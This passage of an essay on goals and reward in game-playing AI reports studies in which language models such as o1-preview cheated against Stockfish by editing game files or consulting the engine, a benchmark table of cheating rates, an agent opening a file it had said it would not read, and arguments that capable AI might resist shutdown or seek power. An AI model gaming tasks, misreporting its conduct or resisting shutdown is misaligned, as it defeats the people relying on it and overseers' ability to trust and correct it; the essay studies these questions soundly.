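The fusion controller's designers removed its ability to operate the coils, which changed its specification but not its reward. They could instead have subtracted points for mechanical strain, but then they would have had to decide how much strain to accept for a given gain in stability. Because the controller could not operate the coils, it did not have to make that tradeoff.

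AlphaZero had this kind of protection from the start, because the rules of chess determined which actions it could take as well as who had won. It could only choose legal moves, so it could not alter the position on the board in any other way, give itself extra time or ask Stockfish for advice. DeepMind never had to forbid or penalise these things.

Restricting an agent's actions reduces the number of things designers need to foresee, but it doesn't fix a faulty score. The boat used only the game's ordinary controls, and the attacker that stalled against KataGo until their games reached the length limit made only legal moves.

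Developers can't protect most language-model agents in the same way. These agents are useful because they can open files, run programs and contact other services, so an agent told to win a game of chess can also take many actions that are not chess moves. The rules of chess don't limit what it can do, so somebody has to tell it to follow them or it has to infer that it should.

### Language models told to beat Stockfish

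In early 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, tested what language models do in this situation. Developers train "reasoning" models by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. The group later wrote in a fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, that it had expected these models to pursue goals more relentlessly than earlier ones and to bypass obstacles even when people would prefer them not to.

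Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to win a chess game against Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. None of the models could have won by playing chess. Each had a scratchpad where it could write out its reasoning before a move, and the researchers could read what it wrote. In one losing position, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against the engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

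*Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reported that some of the models playing chess against Stockfish got help from Stockfish itself. In other games, o1-preview changed the file that recorded the position, so that Stockfish evaluated its game as lost and resigned.

The group ran hundreds of games with each of seven models between 10 January and 13 February 2025. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "chess"* reports that, without any hint from the researchers, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its games, or about one in six of its attempts. The other five models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) did not try to cheat without a hint.

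This only partly fits Palisade's hypothesis. The two models that cheated unprompted were reasoning models, but the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and QwQ did not cheat unprompted. Palisade later repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3 and reports a larger effect.

### Chess and Go in *CheatBench*

All of those models are now out of date. Current evidence comes from *CheatBench*, which Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety published in September 2026. It measures cheating in ten kinds of work, including mathematical research, programming and creative writing. In one category, the agent has to win from 30 chess positions against Stockfish and 20 Go positions against KataGo.

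The instructions describe the opponent as another model's agent in a tournament meant to evaluate the agent's playing ability. They invite the agent to look around the files before its first move. One of these files is the opponent's configuration, which reveals a service that can evaluate positions and rank moves. The agent can also edit the game's files and the opponent's, which can change how the game goes. It has no access to a command line or the web.

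An agent counts as cheating if it asks for help with moves, or if it tries to reach an outside engine or change the game's files, even if the attempt fails. Reading the files doesn't count. Another language model checks the record of each game for cheating.

| Model | Cheating in chess and Go | Average over all ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
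| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

Cheating rates span the full possible range, and a model's behavior in games doesn't reliably predict its behavior elsewhere. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at chess or Go but had one of the highest average cheating rates.

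The rate of cheating also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. In the games, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 50% of the time with its developer's own harness and 94% with a general-purpose one. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 25% to 58%, while Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%. These figures therefore describe a model together with its tools and instructions, and the same model may behave quite differently in another program.

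### Whether such tests invite cheating

A critic could say that Palisade's models did what they were told. The researchers asked them to win, but not to play fairly, against an opponent they could not beat at chess, and gave them a computer they could control. A person in that position might well conclude that the real task was to get around the engine. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish* reports that the researchers thought the word "powerful", in the phrase "win against a powerful chess engine", might have been enough to prompt o1-preview to manipulate the files.

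*CheatBench* tries to avoid this problem by making clear what honest work would be, allowing agents to explore, and making success look possible. That is why the chess games start from winning positions and the instructions don't mention a powerful engine. The instructions don't explicitly forbid engine help either. Phan and colleagues argue that an interviewer doesn't list every form of cheating, and that an explicit ban would turn the exercise into a test of following instructions and hint that someone was checking.

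Phan and colleagues also measured how much the wording of the instructions matters, using another group's chess test from 2026. The test counted consulting an accessible chess engine as cheating, although the instructions did not make clear whether this was allowed. The original instructions said that the test would measure the model's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues replaced this with a sentence about its "chess ability with other players" and changed nothing else. Over 20 games each, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero.

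The objection is therefore largely right about that test. Most of the cheating disappeared when the task stopped looking impossible, and the remaining 15% was only three games. Palisade's study had a similar design, so most of its cheating might also have disappeared if the task had looked possible.

If ambiguity were the whole explanation, a clear instruction should end the cheating. Phan and colleagues tried adding the words "Don't cheat!" to the *CheatBench* tasks:

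| Model | All categories, no reminder | All categories, with reminder | Chess, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 13% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 17% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% | 87% |

Two words in the instructions removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's cheating, so most of its earlier cheating may have come from a wrong guess about what was allowed or from giving little weight to an unstated rule. Neither can explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 26 of 30 chess games after the instructions told it not to. Its average cheating rate was slightly higher after a different reminder, to solve the problem itself and submit its own work.

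Another possibility is that the models recognise the planted opportunity to cheat as a test and treat it as a game. Agents that voiced this suspicion cheated in 75% of cases, and the others in 62%. The comparison gives no sign that suspicion improved behaviour, but it can't show what effect suspicion had, because an agent that looks for shortcuts is also more likely to find the planted one and remark on it.

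Because the designers planted an opportunity to cheat in each task, the rates don't estimate how often these models cheat in ordinary use. A low score shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities, as Phan and colleagues say.

The boat's agent received only a score, so it couldn't learn that people expected it to finish the race. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a lot of text about what people count as cheating, and can sometimes apply what it learned correctly to its own situation. In *CheatBench*'s protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's submitted designs would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at them, but it opened the file with its next command.

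## Whether AlphaZero has winning as its goal

Training adjusted AlphaZero's network only to make better predictions, and programmers wrote the search that turns those predictions into moves. Whether AlphaZero tries to win, as people naturally say it does, depends on which part of the program we mean and on what counts as a goal. Researchers disagree about both, and some use chess programs to argue about much more general AI systems.

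### An objective that the system itself searches for

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer strictly, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone can't establish that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer already did.

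Training is also a search, through possible settings of a network's parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues call its objective the base objective. If training produces a network that runs its own search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and the objective of its search the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective may differ from the base objective, because nobody specifies it and it is whatever gave good results in training. In their example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to search for red things, because all the doors in training are red.

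AlphaZero chooses its moves with three components:

| Component | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search (MCTS) | Programmers wrote it | Looks for moves with a high average score |
| Scores of finished games | The rules of chess | Give +1, 0 or −1 when a line reaches the end of the game |
| Scores of unfinished games | The value network learned them | Estimate the result when a line stops earlier |

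The complete program is an optimizer by this definition because it searches for moves that lead to high scores. It is not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote the search. Hubinger and colleagues call this design hard-coded optimization, where the learned part supplies only the objective. In AlphaZero, the learned part of the objective is the value network's scoring of unfinished games. If the network overrated material, the search would favor moves that won material whenever the lines it examined stopped before the end of the game.

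A mesa-optimizer in AlphaZero would have to be inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues expect a hard-coded search to make one less likely, since the network has less need to learn its own search. Leela's network still learned some look-ahead, but nobody has shown that it compares many lines and picks the best, as the definition of a mesa-optimizer requires.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of why a game like chess favours search. Training can do a total amount of optimization P, and the system will face N situations that each need a different solution. If the trained system does an amount x of optimization itself in each situation, and building that ability costs training f(x), then each situation gets

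(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to spread its remaining effort over all N situations, while the system can direct its own search at the one it faces. Suppose the total training effort P is 1,000, and producing a system that searches with effort x uses f(x) = 10x of it. The total effort applied to each situation is then (1,000 − 10x)/N + x. With 5 situations this is 200 − x, so it is best not to search. With 1,000 situations it is 1 + 0.99x, so more search is always better.

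Chess has far too many positions for a network to learn a separate answer to each during training. But in the model, nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which isn't true of chess. A network can reuse what it learns about king safety in millions of positions, which is one reason AlphaZero-style networks play well even without search.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

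Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that many descriptions of reinforcement learning confuse what reward does to an agent with what the agent aims at when they suggest that a trained agent tries to get reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it or, in Turner's phrase, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it still has no particular reason to press the button itself, because training strengthened its decisions about rubbish, not about the button.

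One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin fit this account well.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can do only one of them. AlphaZero can't face this choice, because it gets the reward for a win if and only if it wins.

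In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. These methods adjust an agent's policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. The agent doesn't predict the results of its actions, whereas AlphaZero does so through its search.

### Branwen's reply

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected that the exception matters more than the rule, because the systems people worry about will plan. Branwen argues that AlphaZero does optimize its reward. Given enough search, it would examine every line to the end of the game, and the true results would replace all the network's estimates. If capturing a piece led to a worse result, the search would reveal this, and AlphaZero would stop favouring the capture. In Branwen's view, the network is only a cache, a store of approximate answers that speeds up the search without changing what it is searching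 for.

Branwen also cites the way programs with this kind of search played Go and chess. They gave up territory or pieces to make a win safer when they were ahead, and took big risks when they were behind. Their search counted only wins and losses, so it gave no credit for a large margin.

Turner didn't accept that AlphaZero is an exception, because its search relies mostly on a learned evaluation, which could track something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree that reward was the target if AlphaZero chose moves mainly by searching for the reward itself.

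Part of this disagreement is about words. Turner counts winning as one of the things AlphaZero might pursue instead of reward, while Branwen treats winning and reward as the same, and within a game of chess they always coincide. There is also a factual question about how much the choice of a move depends on finished games and how much on the network's estimates.

### One position with different amounts of search

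In an invented position, White can capture a rook or give up the queen. The capture leads to a draw, but only if Black defends accurately for dozens of moves. The sacrifice forces checkmate on White's third move, and Black has only one legal reply each time. The network overrates material and misjudges both moves:

| | Capture the rook | Give up the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 98% | 2% |
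| Network's value after the move | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| True result with best play | 0 | +1 |

Without search, the program plays the move its policy rates highest and captures the rook.

With 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used in training, it still captures the rook. The search picks the move with the highest Q + U, and the example counts Q as 0 for a move it hasn't tried. With k = 1.25, the sacrifice's total after 800 simulations is 1.25 × 0.02 × √800, or about 0.71. The capture's total is about 0.74, so the search has not looked at the sacrifice even once. (Random noise in training would sometimes raise the sacrifice's probability enough for the search to try it.)

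The search first tries the sacrifice after about 880 simulations. The network rates the resulting position at −0.6, so the search goes back to the capture for a long time. If each later visit follows the forced line one move further and the network keeps returning −0.6, the fifth visit comes after about 68,000 simulations and reaches checkmate. The rules score checkmate as +1, without using the network's evaluation.

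From then on, every simulation goes to the sacrifice. The sacrifice overtakes the capture after about 136,000 simulations, which would take a little over two seconds at AlphaZero's match speed. The program then gives up its queen, although its network still rates the resulting position as bad.

An unlimited search would follow every line to the end and find that the capture only draws and the sacrifice wins. It would find this no matter how wrong the network's values were, as long as the policy gave every legal move some probability.

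Branwen is therefore right about unlimited search, and also about limited search when the end of the game is close enough. But in an opening position, the search follows hardly any lines to the end of the game, so nearly all the scores are the network's estimates. Turner's description fits these positions better. No real computer can run an unlimited search, and even a very large search can fall far short of one. In some positions with a ring of stones, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits, though an unlimited search would have saved the ring.

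The learned estimates seem to track winning rather than material. They could have tracked something else, as Turner argues, but self-play corrected most of AlphaZero's early reliance on piece values.

Winning is AlphaZero's goal in the sense that its search looks for wins, but this goal comes partly from a rule that people wrote and partly from estimates that the network learned. Changing only the rule would show the influence of each. If the search scored giving checkmate as −1 and the trained network stayed the same, the program would still play for positions that its network rates as winning while the end of the game was far off. Once the search could reach checkmate, the program would avoid giving it.

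### Legal moves and the wider world

Even if AlphaZero has winning as its goal when it chooses moves, it does nothing else to win. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this to argue that it is wrong to describe a chess program as trying to win. The program doesn't set traps for weaker players, look for more games to win or protest when its opponent makes an illegal move. No amount of further training would change this, because training never rewarded any of these things.

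The post accepts that "trying to win" predicts well which legal moves a program will choose. But many goals would lead to the same moves, and only a few of them would look like trying to win anywhere else. Training cannot select those few over the rest. The CoinRun agents' training had the same problem, but for a board-game program the new situation is everything outside the game.

The post was a response to *The Problem*, a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building AI more capable than people. One commenter replied that MIRI expects a superhuman AI trained on much broader tasks to be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board, but doesn't expect a chess program to become dangerous. A MIRI employee who had worked on the text confirmed this, and said MIRI included chess to answer people who think that AI will never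 outperform humans at mental tasks, or never pursue one goal over many steps.

The employee also thinks chess programs are safe because they can do so little, rather than because they have no goals. A person can list every move a chess program could output and see that none is dangerous, but can't do this for a system that can write any text or run any program.

The post's author disagreed that the number of possible outputs is the deciding factor. In the author's view, a language model that can produce any text could still learn to play chess well without acquiring winning in general as a goal, if its training rewarded only good moves. A narrow training task would therefore protect people even when the system has a wide choice of actions.

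The language models that cheated at chess show that a system with more possible actions can try to win by means other than playing chess moves. This doesn't settle the exchange, because the models had broad training and an instruction to win, so their cheating doesn't show that training on chess alone produces a desire to win. Some models never cheated in the same setting, so being able to cheat was not enough to make a model do so.

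### Soares on skill and wanting

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, says a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the system. Soares (2023) applies it to chess in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate, as though checkmate were its goal.

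Soares then argues that wanting in this sense is more or less the same thing as being able to complete long tasks. Long real-world projects run into problems that nobody planned for. A system that changed its aim at each one would rarely finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to its original aim.

He also claims, with even less argument by his own account, that a system need not pursue the target it was trained on. Evolution selected people for having surviving descendants, but people came to want good food, warmth and friends. When they invented contraception, it became clear that they had never been aiming at descendants as such.

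Critics have responded that a chess program does nothing if someone tips over the board. If the program still counts as wanting to win, they argue, wanting in this sense tells us little about how a system will behave in the real world. If it doesn't, a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

Soares can partly answer this, because he treats wanting as a matter of degree and says chess programs want things only in a limited sense. AlphaZero gets around nearly any obstacle that is a chess move, and it can't detect other kinds. But this answer weakens the link he draws between wanting and skill at long tasks. A system's persistence then depends on which obstacles it has learned to handle, and skill at a long task need not carry over to new obstacles. KataGo couldn't handle the ring of stones, even though that obstacle was part of the game it had trained on.

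### From reflexes to planning in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, developed this argument in Chapter 3, "Learning to Want", of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, explains that they mean an AI will behave as though it wants things, by anticipating obstacles and staying focused on an outcome. They don't mean that it will necessarily have feelings or desires like a person's.

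One example in the chapter compares a driver who has memorised a route as a list of turns, such as a sharp left at the petrol station, with a driver who has learned the street map and can plan a route between any two places. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to the chapter, concludes that memorised rules carry over to new situations much less well than the combined abilities to model the world, search for plans and judge outcomes. Training that rewards success should therefore tend to produce these abilities, and they needn't be perfect to be useful.

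AlphaZero has all three, but it learned only the judgement of outcomes. Its programmers supplied the search and the rules, which serve as its map. AlphaZero shows how well the combination works, but not that training alone will produce it. Leela's network is better evidence for that, because it learned a limited amount of look-ahead that nobody had programmed.

The supplement also warns against confusing a system's aims with those of the people who made it. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, wanted scientific fame and promotion, but Deep Blue searched for good chess moves and did not want to make them famous. The book's next chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", is about the difference between a system's training objective and what it ends up pursuing.

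In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable trains on mathematics problems and develops general tendencies, including one "to never waste a scarce resource". *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* explains that this illustrates the argument of Chapter 3. Sable then seeks knowledge and skill for more than the problem it is working on. The agents that collected useless keys did something similar on a small scale.

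Games support some parts of the book's argument better than others. AlphaZero shows that a program can persistently pursue a distant result, and the CoinRun agents show that a learned target can differ from the rewarded one. But Soares also expects a capable system to treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle. He extrapolates this from the general argument about obstacles. The game programs are not evidence for or against it, because none of them could perceive an attempt to shut them down or act against it.

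### Carlsmith's critique

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) agrees that current methods may well produce AI systems with strange motivations, and that an extremely powerful system with slightly wrong long-term goals could create a world that people would find worthless. But he does not accept the conclusion. He thinks developers can aim for something easier, a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power.

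Carlsmith's first objection is to an argument in Chapter 5 of the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, so it could always use more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an AI with a reason to take power may still decide not to, because it may have other motives that count against it and may fear the consequences of failing. He argues that one open-ended preference is enough to decide the question only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI, which he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume.

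He takes more seriously the possibility that developers will deliberately make systems ambitious because customers want help with long projects. But a company that wants good results over several years doesn't need a system that cares about the whole future of the universe. A system could also work towards a long-term result only because it has been instructed to, and stop when its instructions change.

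Carlsmith's alternative depends on motives that concern an action itself rather than its outcome. An agent with a rule against lying refuses to tell a lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. AlphaZero has no such motives. The program enforces the rules of chess separately, and AlphaZero evaluates legal moves only by where they lead.

Chess also illustrates a difficulty that Carlsmith acknowledges, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Suppose a user who dislikes reckless play forbids AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen. The search will choose the best remaining move, which might be to sacrifice both rooks. Similarly, an AI with a strong long-term goal and a rule against lying might find a harmful plan that involves no lies. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to rule out the most important kinds of harmful action in advance, but he calls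 it extremely dangerous to rely on this with AI systems smarter than people.

### Whether good generalisation in chess is reassuring

Carlsmith's other main objection is that the book says too little about how well AI systems generalise from their training. An image classifier may recognise cats in a way no human would and still label nearly all new photographs correctly. He argues that an AI's motives, likewise, only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI will actually meet, even if they don't match human motives exactly.

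Some critics of Yudkowsky find support for this in his early writing about chess. In a 2008 essay, his example of a naive hope about AI was that a neural network could study winning and losing sequences of chess moves and then generate winning ones. He wrote that people in the 1950s had believed AI might be that simple, and were wrong. AlphaZero learns in roughly this way, and what it learned from games against itself also worked against Stockfish.

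His defenders reply that AlphaZero needed a search as well as a network. It did need search to reach its full strength, but networks alone have also played well. In 2016 AlphaGo's policy network, without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program as strong as a good amateur. KataGo's network without search plays like a weak professional. Learning from wins and losses worked much better than the essay suggested, although KataGo's losses show that it can leave serious gaps.

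The essay used chess to introduce a larger worry, that no set of examples could teach a machine what people mean by "good". The success of self-play makes it somewhat more plausible that a network can learn a complicated concept from examples. But AlphaZero had an exact rule for who had won each game and could produce millions of correctly labelled games without asking anyone, while nobody has such a rule for "good". A system may also learn a concept without being guided by it. AlphaZero avoids much of this problem because its programmers connected the value network directly to a search for high values. In a language model, training has to establish the connection between what the model knows and what it does.
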